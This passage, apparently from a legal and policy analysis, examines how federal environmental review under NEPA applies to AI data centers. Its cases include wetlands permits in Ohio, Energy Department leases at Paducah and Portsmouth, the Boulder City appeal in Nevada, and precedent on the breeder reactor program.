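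A right-of-way gives an agency much less to study. If a private campus needs only a power line across public land, the agency must review the line but can probably leave out the campus, because *Seven County* lets agencies disregard separate projects that they do not regulate. *Permitting the AI Boom*, an article in the trade magazine *POWER*, says the ruling should help agencies focus on the effects of what they authorize. The public may also have less chance to object. Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* reports that the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, has stopped taking comments on some draft impact statements after 46 years of doing so.

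NEPA can apply to a data center on private land if the project needs a wetlands permit. Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, a developer needs permission from the Army Corps of Engineers to put soil or other fill into waters under federal jurisdiction, which include many streams and wetlands. For an individual permit, the Corps reviews the particular project and prepares environmental documents. It has long limited that review to the work that needs its permission and any other parts of the project over which it has enough control. The Corps may never examine a campus's buildings if the permit is for a road that crosses one stream at the edge of the site, but it has a harder time leaving them out if they stand on filled wetlands.

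Most developers would rather use a nationwide permit, which approves a category of work in advance. The Corps can issue one for up to five years, after public notice and a chance for a hearing, if the activities are similar and do only minimal harm, separately and together. It reviews the category under NEPA when it issues the permit. After that, a developer may need only to notify the local Corps office, which checks that the project qualifies and can add conditions or require an individual permit. In most cases the developer may start work if the office has not answered within 45 days of a complete notice, but it must wait for written approval if the project might affect protected species or historic sites.

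The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers took an average of 55 days to process these notices in fiscal year 2024, compared with 253 days for a standard individual permit, according to its *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026). The Corps argues that this difference protects streams, because developers redesign their projects to do less damage and qualify for the faster route. That is plausible, but the incentive applies only to damage to water, so developers gain nothing under this program by using less electricity or making less noise.

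Federal funding is less likely to bring a project under NEPA than it was before 2023. A grant or loan triggers review only if the agency has sufficient control over how the recipient uses the money, for example through a right to approve the design. The review covers what the agency funds, so an agency that funds a substation would have to review the substation but not necessarily the data center that buys the power.

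Electricity from a federal utility is the least certain of the four. The Tennessee Valley Authority is a federal agency, so NEPA applies to the power plants and lines it builds. The statute has no special rule for selling power to a private customer, so whether it covers a sale depends on the general test of control. Opponents have a reasonable argument that it does if the authority can refuse a very large load and the data center could not open without that power, but a poor one if the company could easily generate its own power or the authority must serve the customer. Even if NEPA applied to the sale, the authority would mainly have to study its own new plants and lines, and could probably treat the customer's buildings as a separate project.

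### Buck Canyon, Ohio

A wetlands permit can reveal little about a large site, as a case in Adams County, on the Ohio River, shows. On 18 February 2026, the Corps verified that work at the 1,016-acre Buck Canyon site, near the former J.M. Stuart coal plant, qualified for Nationwide Permit 39, which covers commercial and institutional developments. The applicant, 68 Yards LLC, plans twelve buildings, internal roads and five stormwater basins, according to *Army Corps approves Buck Canyon site work amid ongoing data center questions* (Applegate, 2026).

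A project of that size could use a permit for minimal harm because eligibility depends on the damage to federally protected waters. Permit 39 allows a developer to destroy up to half an acre of them. Buck Canyon would permanently destroy 1,893 feet of streams and 0.06 acres of wetlands, and the company must pay to restore or protect 4,281 feet of streams elsewhere. It told the Corps it also expected to clear about 320 acres of forest, almost a third of the site. The company asked the state for permission to fill another 0.74 acres of wetlands, which are isolated from other waters.

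The Corps examined more than the streams. It attached eleven special conditions, including protection for endangered bats and mussels and a 100-foot buffer around three cemeteries. But nobody had to study how a data center would affect the electricity supply or how much water it would use for cooling. According to WCPO's *Adams County data center gets federal permit, as voters sign petitions*, the local utility said in a filing that it expects a data center near the Stuart plant to need 1,300 megawatts by 2032, 31 times the county's annual power consumption.

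The Corps held no comment period for the project. The public could comment before the Corps issued that version of Permit 39 in 2021, but no resident could have known then that it would apply to Buck Canyon. WCPO, a Cincinnati television station, obtained the verification through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in March, while residents were collecting signatures against data centers. "How is that possible when nobody got a question," asked Amy Crumley, one of the residents. Dieter Moeller, who has built an observatory nearby, supports data centers in principle but worries about glare in the night sky. He had already spent more than $3 million on about 900 acres of surrounding land, partly as a buffer. An EIS on the whole campus could have compared types of lighting, but the Corps had no reason to do so when reviewing a stream crossing.

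County leaders said in March that they had received no formal proposal from a data center developer, although the county's economic development director had confirmed that companies were exploring the old power plant sites. The application describes "light industrial buildings". The company could therefore prepare the site before anyone had to disclose who would use the buildings or for what.

With an individual permit, residents would have received a public notice and a review of this particular project, but probably not a study of the data center's power demand, since the Corps does not regulate electricity. The residents had a better chance of stopping the project through local government, and one of their petitions asked the county for rural zoning. On 2 March the trustees of Sprigg Township, where the site is located, passed a voluntary one-year moratorium on data centers.

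### Executive Order 14318

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large AI data centers. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI training, inference (running a trained model), simulation or synthetic data generation. It also covers the infrastructure and equipment these facilities depend on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, gas and nuclear power equipment, chips and network switches.

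Such a project qualifies for the order's benefits in any one of four ways:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of load.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Almost any large AI campus would qualify on size alone, and the last route lets a secretary add smaller projects. None of the four routes depends on how capable or dangerous the AI model might be.

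Trump gave agencies ten days to tell CEQ which of their existing categorical exclusions could help build these projects. He also told CEQ to coordinate new ones, which agencies could justify on "any sufficient basis". Other parts of the order open federal land to developers and help qualifying projects become "covered projects" under a law called FAST-41. That status brings a public timetable and the two-year limit on lawsuits, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Data Centers and Permitting Reform* (2025) explains.

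The order's most aggressive provision presumes that an agency lacks substantial control over a project if federal aid covers less than half of the total cost. An agency could give $4.9 billion toward a $10 billion data center and still presume that its aid needs no NEPA review. The presumption could matter often, because Trump also directed the Commerce Department in the same order to organize loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects.

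The presumption can be challenged because the statute refers to control, not to a share of costs. An agency that pays 20 percent but approves every design decision may have more control than one that pays 60 percent with no conditions. A president can tell agencies how to apply a law but cannot amend it, and after *Loper Bright* a judge does not have to accept an agency's reading. Law professor James Coleman said the order could speed up projects but was not a "silver bullet that gets you out of NEPA review", and he expected courts to interpret the statute for themselves (University of Minnesota Law School, *Prof. James Coleman Quoted in E & E News About Environmental Review*, 2025). A developer could not rely on the order in court because, by its own terms, it creates no enforceable rights.

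### What agencies have adopted since

The Corps acted on the part of the order about water. Trump had asked the Army to consider a separate nationwide permit for this kind of project. The Corps instead made data centers explicitly eligible for nationwide permits in the package it finalized in January 2026, whose only new permit was for fish passage, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026). The environmental group NRDC criticized the change as a new shortcut for data centers in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*. The new permits took effect on 15 March 2026, almost four weeks after the Buck Canyon verification, so developers of large sites could evidently use the old ones too. The change mainly gives them certainty that they qualify.

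In *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (April 2026), the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) told agencies to check for a categorical exclusion before they begin any longer study. CEQ reads "normally", the key word in the definition of an exclusion, as "considerably more often than not". An agency that creates an exclusion must compile a record of evidence, such as earlier assessments that found no significant impact.

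Adopting another agency's exclusion is even easier. Since 2023, agencies have been able to do this by consulting the other agency, telling the public and documenting the adoption. CEQ warns them against adding a comment period. Its searchable list has more than 2,000 exclusions. An agency may keep using an adopted exclusion after the original agency withdraws it, as long as the reasons for it remain valid. The White House counted 195 adoptions across the government by June 2026 (*Trump Administration NEPA Reforms*, 2026), but that figure covers every kind of project.

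Two of the Energy Department's exclusions could matter for AI. The first, in the Department of Energy's *Notice of New Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors (February 2026)* (2026), covers advanced nuclear reactors from siting to decommissioning, so a reactor that powers a data center might need neither an EA nor an EIS from the department. The second, which the department adopted from the Coast Guard in July 2026, covers new construction that meets four conditions listed in the Department of Energy's *DOE Adoption of U.S. Coast Guard CX L14 (July 13, 2026)* (2026): the project must substantially comply with local zoning, stand on heavily developed or previously disturbed land, add few vehicles, and match nearby buildings in scale. The last condition should rule out a very large campus in most places, but a campus built among the enormous buildings of an old industrial complex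 might satisfy it.

These shortcuts create legal risk for developers who use them. Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*, another law firm's analysis, notes that agencies previously had to seek comments before creating an exclusion, and that projects relying on the new process may be more open to legal challenge. Beveridge & Diamond's *Shifts in NEPA Affecting Data Center Development* predicts leaner reviews but possible delays from challenges to the new rules. The Ninth Circuit rejected the Forest Service's exclusion for clearing brush because the evidence behind it was poor, and a court could apply the same test to an exclusion for data centers.

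A developer that cannot avoid review can pay to shorten it. POWER explains that a 2025 law entitles developers that pay 125 percent of the review's expected cost to an environmental assessment within 180 days or an environmental impact statement within a year.

Congress has since passed another set of changes, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate approved by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026. The bill would amend NEPA and the Clean Water Act, limit judicial review and make data centers cover their energy costs, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Oregon's two senators wanted to add a ban on data centers on public land, but the Senate passed the bill without it. The House passed the bill by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176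 Vote* (2026). It was on its way to the president on 2 December, when the White House published *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026).

### The chip-factory exemption

Under President Biden, Congress had already exempted part of the AI supply chain from NEPA. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered large subsidies for building semiconductor factories in the United States. Many of these were private projects on private land that would otherwise have had little to do with NEPA, but a federal grant could make them subject to review. Chip companies lobbied against the extra review, Semafor reported, while some Democrats argued that an exemption would undermine climate policy.

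Biden signed the exemption on 2 October 2024. Under the U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), a subsidy from the main program is not a major federal action if the project meets any one of three conditions: it began by the end of 2024, the aid is a loan or loan guarantee, or the grants cover no more than 10 percent of the project's cost. The act also created exclusions for some projects that meet none of these conditions. One covers a factory expansion on a site where the company already does similar work, as long as the expansion does not more than double the developed area or supporting infrastructure.

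Congress removed only the subsidy as a trigger for NEPA review. A chip factory that fills wetlands still needs a permit from the Corps, and NEPA still applies to that permit. The act also leaves pollution laws in force. But Congress created no substitute for NEPA review, so the public no longer gets a federal study of projects where the subsidy was the only trigger.

For AI, the act is a precedent for exempting an industry because the government considers it strategic. Two of the three conditions concern timing and the form of the aid, and none depends on how much water a factory uses or what chemicals it handles. The act also weakens the case for Trump's 50 percent presumption. Congress evidently thought it needed a law to exempt grants as small as 10 percent, which would have been odd if the 2023 amendments already exempted anything below half. The administration can answer that Congress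 wanted certainty for chip makers and did not mean to interpret the general rule. The 2025 order covers chips, so a good test of it would be a lawsuit over a factory with a 30 percent grant, which would exceed the act's 10 percent limit but benefit from the presumption.

### If the government built it

These forms of federal involvement all matter because the builder is a private company. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental task. *So You Want to Ignore an Environmental Law* (2025), an analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, concluded that such a program would trigger NEPA and the other main environmental laws.

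That conclusion follows from the statute, because the first exclusion covers only non-federal actions and a government that designs, funds and builds its own data centers controls them. The same data center could therefore need an EIS if the Energy Department built it but no review if a private company did.

The Foundation for American Innovation considered an emergency in which the government had to expand its computing power in less than a year to keep ahead of China. It argued that officials would then have to use exemptions and waivers, and it surveyed those available under NEPA, the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. The last three explicitly allow exemptions. The president can exempt federal facilities from many air and water pollution requirements, a year at a time, if he finds it to be in the country's "paramount interest". A committee of senior officials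 must grant an exemption from the Endangered Species Act if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security.

NEPA's text gives the president no such power. An agency can use a categorical exclusion, keep classified parts of a review secret, or act under emergency procedures like those the Energy Department kept in its regulations. Only an exemption passed by Congress, like the one for chip factories, would certainly free a whole government AI program from NEPA.

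## What review have AI data centers on federal land received?

NEPA applies most strongly to private data centers when they are on federal land. By December 2026, the Energy Department had leased land for AI campuses at two former uranium enrichment plants. The Bureau of Land Management approved a data center in the Nevada desert in June, but the approval fell through by October. Neither agency wrote an EA or an EIS on a data center before making these decisions.

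### The Energy Department's sites

The department's program began under President Biden. On 14 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14141, which required the Energy and Defense departments each to find at least three sites that they could lease to private builders of "frontier AI data centers", meaning those able to produce models at or near the state of the art. The order also called for a programmatic review of AI data centers. Such a review covers a whole program, and later reviews of single projects can build on it. One study might have covered cooling methods, backup generators and demand on the grid, so that each site's review could concentrate on the local aquifer and wildlife.

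President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 with an order that also speeds up data center permits, but he kept the plan to lease the land. The department had asked companies in April about 16 possible sites. On 24 July Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose four of them, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, and the department invited bids for each that fall. The table also includes Portsmouth, which was on the April list but was not one of the four.

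| Site | Land | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | 44,000 acres on offer | Applications due 7 November 2025, with selections expected by 19 December |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres in two areas | Proposals due 1 December 2025 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 250 to 450 acres, from tracts totaling more than 3,100 | Proposals due 6 December 2025; contractor chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
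| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | Offers due 30 January 2026; lease cleared in May; developers announced in July |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 189 acres | Lease cleared in November 2025; partnership announced in March 2026 |

The department cleared a lease at Portsmouth before bidding had closed at most of the chosen sites (Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Paducah). At Savannah River, where the government once made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, the department picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power plant, according to the Associated Press. The department can still study the environmental effects of the project before it signs that lease.

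Of the four chosen sites, Paducah has the largest plans so far. The Department of Energy named Brookfield, an investment firm, as developer of a 1.8-gigawatt campus there in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), published on 29 July. NextEra Energy plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the site. The department puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031. It says it is leasing the land to win the AI race, add power generation and create jobs. It also argues that the project will lower local bills by producing more electricity than the campus needs.

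The solicitations made the tenants responsible for building, running and removing their data centers. They asked for an aggressive schedule, with six to 18 months for development and one to two years for construction. The law firm Perkins Coie expected the winning companies to go through NEPA review after the awards. It saw no substantial exemption in the terms and warned that permitting could make the schedule hard to meet.

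### The exclusion for property transfers

The Department of Energy cleared the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah under a categorical exclusion called "Property transfers" (B1.24). Ryan Callihan, the NEPA compliance officer, signed the *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* for the Portsmouth lease on 17 November 2025. He ticked three boxes to confirm that the lease fitted the exclusion, that there were "no extraordinary circumstances" that might affect the significance of its effects, and that the proposal "has not been segmented to meet the definition of a categorical exclusion."

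Callihan gave no reasons for these findings. His description of the proposal covers the acreage, the location and the laws that permit the lease, including a regulation on transferring land at nuclear sites for economic development. It does not mention a data center or any other use. On 4 May 2026 he signed the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* for 785 acres at Paducah. He again ticked all three boxes and named no use.

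The omission matters because of the conditions attached to B1.24. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the exclusion covers a land transfer only if, under the land's reasonably foreseeable uses, there is no potential for a release of substances that could threaten public health or the environment and no potential for the transfer to change the property's impacts significantly. The exclusions in that part of the regulations also share general conditions, one of which rules out disturbing old contamination in a way that would cause uncontrolled releases, a real concern at a former enrichment plant.

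An officer who applies B1.24 therefore has to consider what the tenant is likely to do with the land. At Paducah, the department had announced the intended use six months before Callihan signed the form, in a solicitation that identified about 785 acres for development and stated that the lease was for building and operating "AI data center and energy generation infrastructure". According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026), the campus will occupy about 785 acres of leased land, so this is almost certainly the same parcel.

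Adding 1.8 gigawatts of computing seems unlikely to leave the land's impacts roughly as they were, because the main activity there since the enrichment plant closed in 2013 has been cleanup. The exclusion's own conditions refer to foreseeable uses. If the department argued that it was judging only the signing of a lease, which disturbs no soil, it would have to explain why an advertised use was not foreseeable.

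The intended use of the Portsmouth land appeared in the paperwork five months later. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* of 29 April 2026, which covers an environmental site assessment of the same 189 acres, describes the land as intended "specifically for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Cloud data centers". It names the tenant as Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, which had leased the property by then.

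In the first phase of the Portsmouth lease, the tenant must determine whether the campus is feasible and what permits, design and construction it needs, and must substantially complete the environmental site assessment. Such an assessment examines a property, usually for contamination. Unlike an EA under NEPA, it does not compare alternatives or evaluate how a future data center would affect its neighbors. The department also excluded the site assessment from NEPA review, under a categorical exclusion for site characterization and monitoring, and did not mention any later NEPA review of construction on the form.

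### Has the department split up the projects?

A critic could argue that the department has segmented the Portsmouth campus by treating the lease and the site assessment as small, harmless actions and leaving the buildings out of both. In its defense, the department could cite the exception in its procedures for phased projects with a real decision at the end of each phase. There is also a practical case for waiting until after the first phase, when reviewers would have a design to work from, because nobody can calculate the noise of a cooling system before an engineer has chosen one.

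Whether this defense succeeds depends on what the lease allows the department to refuse. The D.C. Circuit considered a similar question in *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983). The Forest Service had supported oil and gas leases in a roadless part of Idaho and Wyoming without an EIS, and planned to review drilling when a company proposed it. On some of the land, the leases let the government put conditions on drilling but not forbid it. The court held that issuing those leases was a decision to allow drilling, so the government had to either prepare an EIS first or keep the power to forbid drilling.

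If the department can still stop the Portsmouth campus after the first phase, it can review the design then, and the early exclusion may have done little harm. But if the lease already entitles the tenant to build once it has its other permits, the department made its main decision in November 2025 and has little left to review. NEPA would then apply to the construction only through any permits other agencies must issue.

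Even if a department has kept the power to refuse a data center, refusing will be harder after it has chosen a tenant and announced the investment. A later review could still change the cooling system or layout, but it is less likely to lead the department to decide against having a data center at all. An EIS written before the lease would have had to consider that option.

A lawsuit over these leases would test how far the deference required by *Seven County* extends. The department would ask the court to defer to its judgment on whether the leases have significant effects and where one project ends and another begins. The plaintiffs could point to agency documents that are hard to reconcile, a kind of evidence that has still won cases since that ruling. At Paducah, they could compare a solicitation for AI data centers with a form that does not mention any use of the land.

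### The request for an independent study at Paducah

Some residents near the Paducah site want someone else to do the study. *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah's former nuclear plant* (Niemeyer, 2026) reports that the site has been on the federal Superfund list of badly contaminated places since 1994. The Energy Department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, partly because of a large plume of contaminated groundwater.

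The data center is also one of several projects there. The startup General Matter has leased part of the site to enrich uranium, and another company, Global Laser Enrichment, plans to spend almost $1.8 billion on a plant nearby. Residents formed a group, Protect McCracken County, to oppose the uranium projects. In May 2026 Erica Moore, who helped start the group, suggested to county officials that the nuclear startups and any AI company share the cost of an environmental impact study.

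Moore told Niemeyer that the group does not oppose development in general. It wants an independent assessment of the data center and the nuclear projects together because "nobody's doing it". She called the request "very reasonable" for a Superfund site. According to WTOP, the group has also noted that the work is beside a river that supplies drinking water to five million people downstream.

The old government-wide regulations required a study of cumulative effects, which is close to what she wants, although the agency did the study itself or supervised it. The question of such a study did not arise in the Paducah lease review because the department found that the lease needed no EA or EIS.

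George Bray, the mayor of Paducah, supports the data center and said an independent study was not "really in the cards". He argued that the federal government controls the site and that nobody had settled who would pay for a study or choose the firm to conduct it. He thought local regulation could still protect residents. Under NEPA, an applicant can pay for the review. But the review would still lack the independence Moore wants, because the agency responsible for it would also be the project's landlord and main promoter.

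Byron Gary, a lawyer at the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, said that any plan to build on the contaminated land or take water from beneath it needs great care, and that a gas plant of this size would matter for the climate. He also wanted to be sure that the department would not get around permitting requirements and that ordinary customers would not subsidize the new power plants and lines. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the agreement to supply the campus with power. It can reject the agreement, an authority that NEPA does not give anyone, but its decision about electric service would not replace a study of the groundwater.

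### The PORTS Technology Campus

The 189 leased acres in Ohio are a small part of what the government and its partners have planned. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes a "frontier training AI data center" with new gas-fired generation and grid upgrades, on Energy Department land and nearby private land. The complex would demand 10 gigawatts, more than five times as much power as the Paducah campus. The council, a federal agency that coordinates permits for large projects, says the complex would be the largest AI data center in the world. The sponsor is SB Energy, and the partners include the investment group SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio.

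The project became a covered project under FAST-41 in June 2026, the first in the program's high-performance computing category. It still needs a NEPA review. The Army Corps of Engineers leads that review because the developers need its permission to fill streams and wetlands and, under section 10 of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, to work in navigable waters.

The Corps is preparing an EA. The review covers about 1,300 acres of private land next to the Energy Department site, according to *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), the project's public page on the government's Permitting Dashboard. The page lists two data center buildings, access roads, administrative buildings, substations, parking and yards for construction materials, but not the land that the department has leased.

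The federal land has had only exclusions, while the private land next to it is getting an EA, which is the opposite of what one would expect from NEPA. This is because the Corps has to decide on a permit for the private land, whereas the Energy Department treated its own decision as a property transfer. A resident who wants to know the effects of the whole complex may have to piece them together from the Corps's EA, the department's forms and state permits.

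The page does not list the gas plants either. The Corps may still consider them in the EA, but *Seven County* allows it to treat them as a separate project outside its authority. However, the Permitting Council has publicly described the power generation as part of the same project, and opponents could cite that description if the Corps reviews only the data center.

The Corps chose an EA despite the size of the complex. It may think significant effects are unlikely within the part it regulates, or it may not yet know whether they are likely, in which case an EIS could still follow.

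The timetable was extended once, on 28 September 2026, when the council's executive director granted the Corps's request for more time to finish both the EA and the permit decision. The dashboard later showed two of the four review and permitting processes complete and estimated that the rest would finish by 29 January 2027. The public can learn what the computers are for from the word "training" in the project's official description, but the Corps's permits concern water, and nothing in the published scope suggests that the Corps will study the models.

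### The solar farm's review at Boulder City

The case that has gone furthest is in Nevada, where opponents successfully challenged a shortcut in environmental review. In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management allowed Townsite Solar 2 to build a solar farm with batteries on about 76 acres of public land near Boulder City, outside Las Vegas. The farm would have generated up to 19 megawatts. The bureau prepared an environmental assessment (EA), published a draft and responded to 12 public comments.

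In 2025 the company, an affiliate of a Houston hedge fund, decided to build a data center instead. It pursued two adjacent sites, one belonging to the bureau and one to the city. The city made the company start from "square one" so that residents could comment on the new use, according to the Boulder City Review's *Data center proposal withdrawn*. In May 2026 the city's planning commission recommended rejecting the proposal. The bureau amended the company's federal right-of-way on 26 June to allow the data center, and the company withdrew its application to the city.

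Janelle Sorenson, who had campaigned against the data center on city land, said residents were "just really kept in the dark" about the federal approval, the Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026) reports. The city lost influence and the estimated $2.3 million a year it had stood to receive in rent and taxes. The company's last publicly disclosed rent payment for the federal plot, in 2023, was $1,207.67.

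The bureau had used a Determination of NEPA Adequacy, a checklist on which an agency records that an earlier review already covers a new proposal. This makes sense when little has changed, such as when a solar company switches panel models. Here the bureau decided that a data center was substantially the same as the solar farm. Bruce Sillitoe, its Las Vegas field manager, found that the public involvement in the solar farm's review was "adequate for the new proposed action", according to the Boulder City Review's *Loophole lets data center evade public's scrutiny*.

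Mike Ford, who spent 25 years at the Bureau of Land Management and once led its public lands policy, called this interpretation of the law "unprecedented in my personal experience". In its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*, the bureau defended the approval as consistent with Trump's order on data center permits. The order directs agencies to move faster, but it does not make an earlier review adequate for a new project. In a July letter, Titus (2026), a member of Congress from Nevada, asked the bureau what public consultation it had done before amending the right-of-way. She later said that members of Congress had received no direct answer.

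The two projects would use the land differently, because a solar farm sends power to the grid while a data center draws power from it and keeps diesel generators for outages. The company's plans allow for up to half a million gallons of water a day during up to 18 months of construction, according to KTNV's *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight*. At that maximum rate, a year of construction would use about 560 acre-feet, enough to cover 560 acres one foot deep.

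The data center should need far less water in operation than during construction, because it would cool its computers with air and a closed loop of fluid. Filling the loop would take a one-time 400,000 gallons. Accounts of the project's size differ. KTNV reports four buildings of 300,000 square feet each, while the law firm Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026) gives 300,000 square feet for the whole project.

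### The appeals board's decision

The city and two environmental groups, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club, appealed the approval to the Interior Board of Land Appeals. The board is a panel of administrative judges in the Interior Department, which also includes the bureau. On 1 September 2026, about ten weeks after the approval, the board issued a stay that stopped the project while it considered the appeals.

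To get a stay, the opponents had to show that they were likely to win. The board found that they were, because a data center differs from a solar farm in design, function, energy use and environmental effects. According to Beatty Wozniak's analysis, the solar farm would have taken 12 months to build and the data center 18, but the bureau described both as taking "12 to 18 months". The board said this wording masked a 50 percent increase in the impacts of construction.

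The company argued that a pause would be expensive. The board treated the company's carrying costs and capital at risk as consequences of a temporary delay that did not outweigh the case for a stay. It also considered the administration's view of AI as a national priority, but applied the same NEPA standard that it uses for pipelines and oil wells. The company's promises to limit light pollution and follow industry best practices counted in its favor, but the board held that they could not replace an analysis of the data center itself.

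The bureau had never consulted Boulder City. The city manager, Ned Thomas, warned in an affidavit that the city might have to provide police, fire and emergency services for the site. The company replies that it would cover every cost of serving the project. An ordinary EA would have been a natural place to examine both claims before the approval.

The project had lost its approval by mid-October, but sources differ on how. KTNV reports that the bureau withdrew the approval to reconsider it before the board made a final ruling. News From The States' *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back* (2026) describes a formal rejection, after the board affirmed that the bureau must conduct a separate environmental review. Either way, the company needs a new review and a new approval before it can build. The bureau was still re-evaluating the project in early December, according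 to KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules*.

The new scrutiny may not change the outcome. One bureau employee, who spoke to KTNV anonymously, called it "lip service" and considered eventual approval a foregone conclusion. NEPA would allow approval, but residents now have a chance to give the bureau their evidence about water, noise and emergency services before it decides.

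The shortcut did not save the company much time. Under the one-year limit, an EA begun when the company applied in 2025 would have been due by the end of 2026. Instead, at that point the company had no approval and still faced a review. A developer who expects a serious legal challenge may therefore be better off starting with an EA. Beatty Wozniak, which advises energy companies, recommends thorough analysis for this reason.

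The case is a limited guide to what would happen at Portsmouth or Paducah. The board decides appeals against the land bureau and has no authority over the Energy Department, so opponents of the department's decisions would have to sue in federal court. Under *Seven County*, those courts must defer to agencies, whereas the board was reviewing a decision by its own agency. The bureau's mistake was also unusually plain. The bureau claimed that a study of solar panels covered a data center, while the Energy Department claimed only that a lease was a transfer of property.

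### Pending applications and the proposed ban

Other data centers proposed for public land are awaiting decisions. CNA's *At least 17 data center campuses proposed on US public lands* reported in October 2026 that the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, had counted at least 35 pending or active applications related to data centers, on more than 24,000 acres in six western states. Seventeen were for data center campuses and 13 for infrastructure such as pipelines and transmission lines.

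At least one of these projects may follow the usual order of review. Copia Digital has discussed a data center on about 3,000 acres of the bureau's land in southern Idaho, where a planned wind farm stalled. According to KIVI's *Data center eyed for Jerome, Lincoln desert where Lava Ridge stalled*, the bureau said it was at least a year away from a notice of intent and public scoping. If the bureau keeps to that plan, residents will be able to raise the water shortage, which a county commissioner has already mentioned, before it commits any land. For another Idaho project, the Rhea Data Center, the bureau has invited two counties to join the review as cooperating agencies. Lincoln County Commissioner Rebecca Wood said this gives the counties "a seat at the table" without implying that they agree.

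In November 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity and 115 other groups asked the government for a moratorium on new data centers on public land until it has a comprehensive policy on their water, energy and other impacts. The groups want tribal nations, local communities and the public to have a say in that policy. The policy would serve a similar purpose to the programmatic review in Biden's order, but the moratorium would also prevent agencies from signing leases in the meantime.

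The No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act would go further and prohibit large AI data centers and their supporting infrastructure on federally managed land. The bill was still a proposal in December 2026. Titus, who fought the Boulder City approval, would allow data centers on some public land because she thinks the country may need some of them to compete with China. She would put them on military bases or the Nevada nuclear test site, away from towns.

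A ban would protect the land, but it would also remove the leases that bring these projects under NEPA. Developers who moved to private land might need only a wetlands permit, as at Buck Canyon, or no federal decision at all. They would then depend more on local governments. This would have suited opponents in Boulder City, where the planning commission had recommended rejecting the data center after hearing from residents. In November, nearly 71 percent of voters there opposed allowing data centers on a large area of city land, according to the Arizona Daily Star opinion column *Voters rejected data centers. Washington should listen*. Elsewhere, a county that wants the tax revenue could approve a campus without anyone having to write an environmental study.

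## Can NEPA review a technology as well as the building that houses it?

The reviews at Portsmouth, Paducah and Boulder City have dealt with land, water and wetlands, and none has covered what people might do with the AI models. NEPA's text gives some reason to think an agency might have to study those uses too, because its declaration of policy mentions new technology. The D.C. Circuit relied on that passage in two rulings, one on nuclear reactors and one on engineered bacteria. The Supreme Court has since narrowed what those rulings allow.

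### Breeder reactors

An ordinary nuclear reactor splits uranium-235, which is scarce. A breeder reactor also turns the far more common uranium-238 into plutonium, which can fuel other reactors. After about ten years, a typical breeder would have made enough plutonium to refuel itself and a second reactor of the same size.

The Atomic Energy Commission began planning for a breeder reactor industry in the 1960s. In 1971 President Nixon promised a successful demonstration by 1980. Congress gave the program $130 million for fiscal year 1972, and the commission expected to spend more than $2 billion in all. The commission predicted that by 2000 the country's breeder reactors would have as much generating capacity as all its power plants had in the early 1970s.

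The commission agreed that it needed an EIS for each major test facility and demonstration plant, and had already written two. It refused to write one for the whole program, an EIS that would have covered the hundreds of commercial plants that utilities might later build. Its lawyers argued that NEPA applied only to individual facilities and that a wider study would be premature. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued over the refusal.

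Wright (1973) held for the D.C. Circuit in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* that the breeder reactor program needed its own impact statement immediately. He compared developing the breeder to granting a lease or a permit, because utilities could not build breeder plants until the technology existed. He also thought that billions of dollars of investment would create pressure to use the technology. If the commission studied only one plant at a time, it would review the technology after the government had in practice chosen it.

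The harder question was when the duty began. The trial judge had put it to the plaintiffs' lawyer this way: nobody needs an EIS for E = mc², and somebody surely needs one before there are a thousand breeder plants, so where in between does the duty arise? Wright answered that a statement written too early would be guesswork, while one written too late would come after the money had gone. He proposed weighing four questions:

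- How likely is the technology to become commercially viable, and how soon?
- How much does the agency already know about its effects, and about the alternatives?
- How far is the program committing resources and closing off other options?
- How severe would the environmental effects be?

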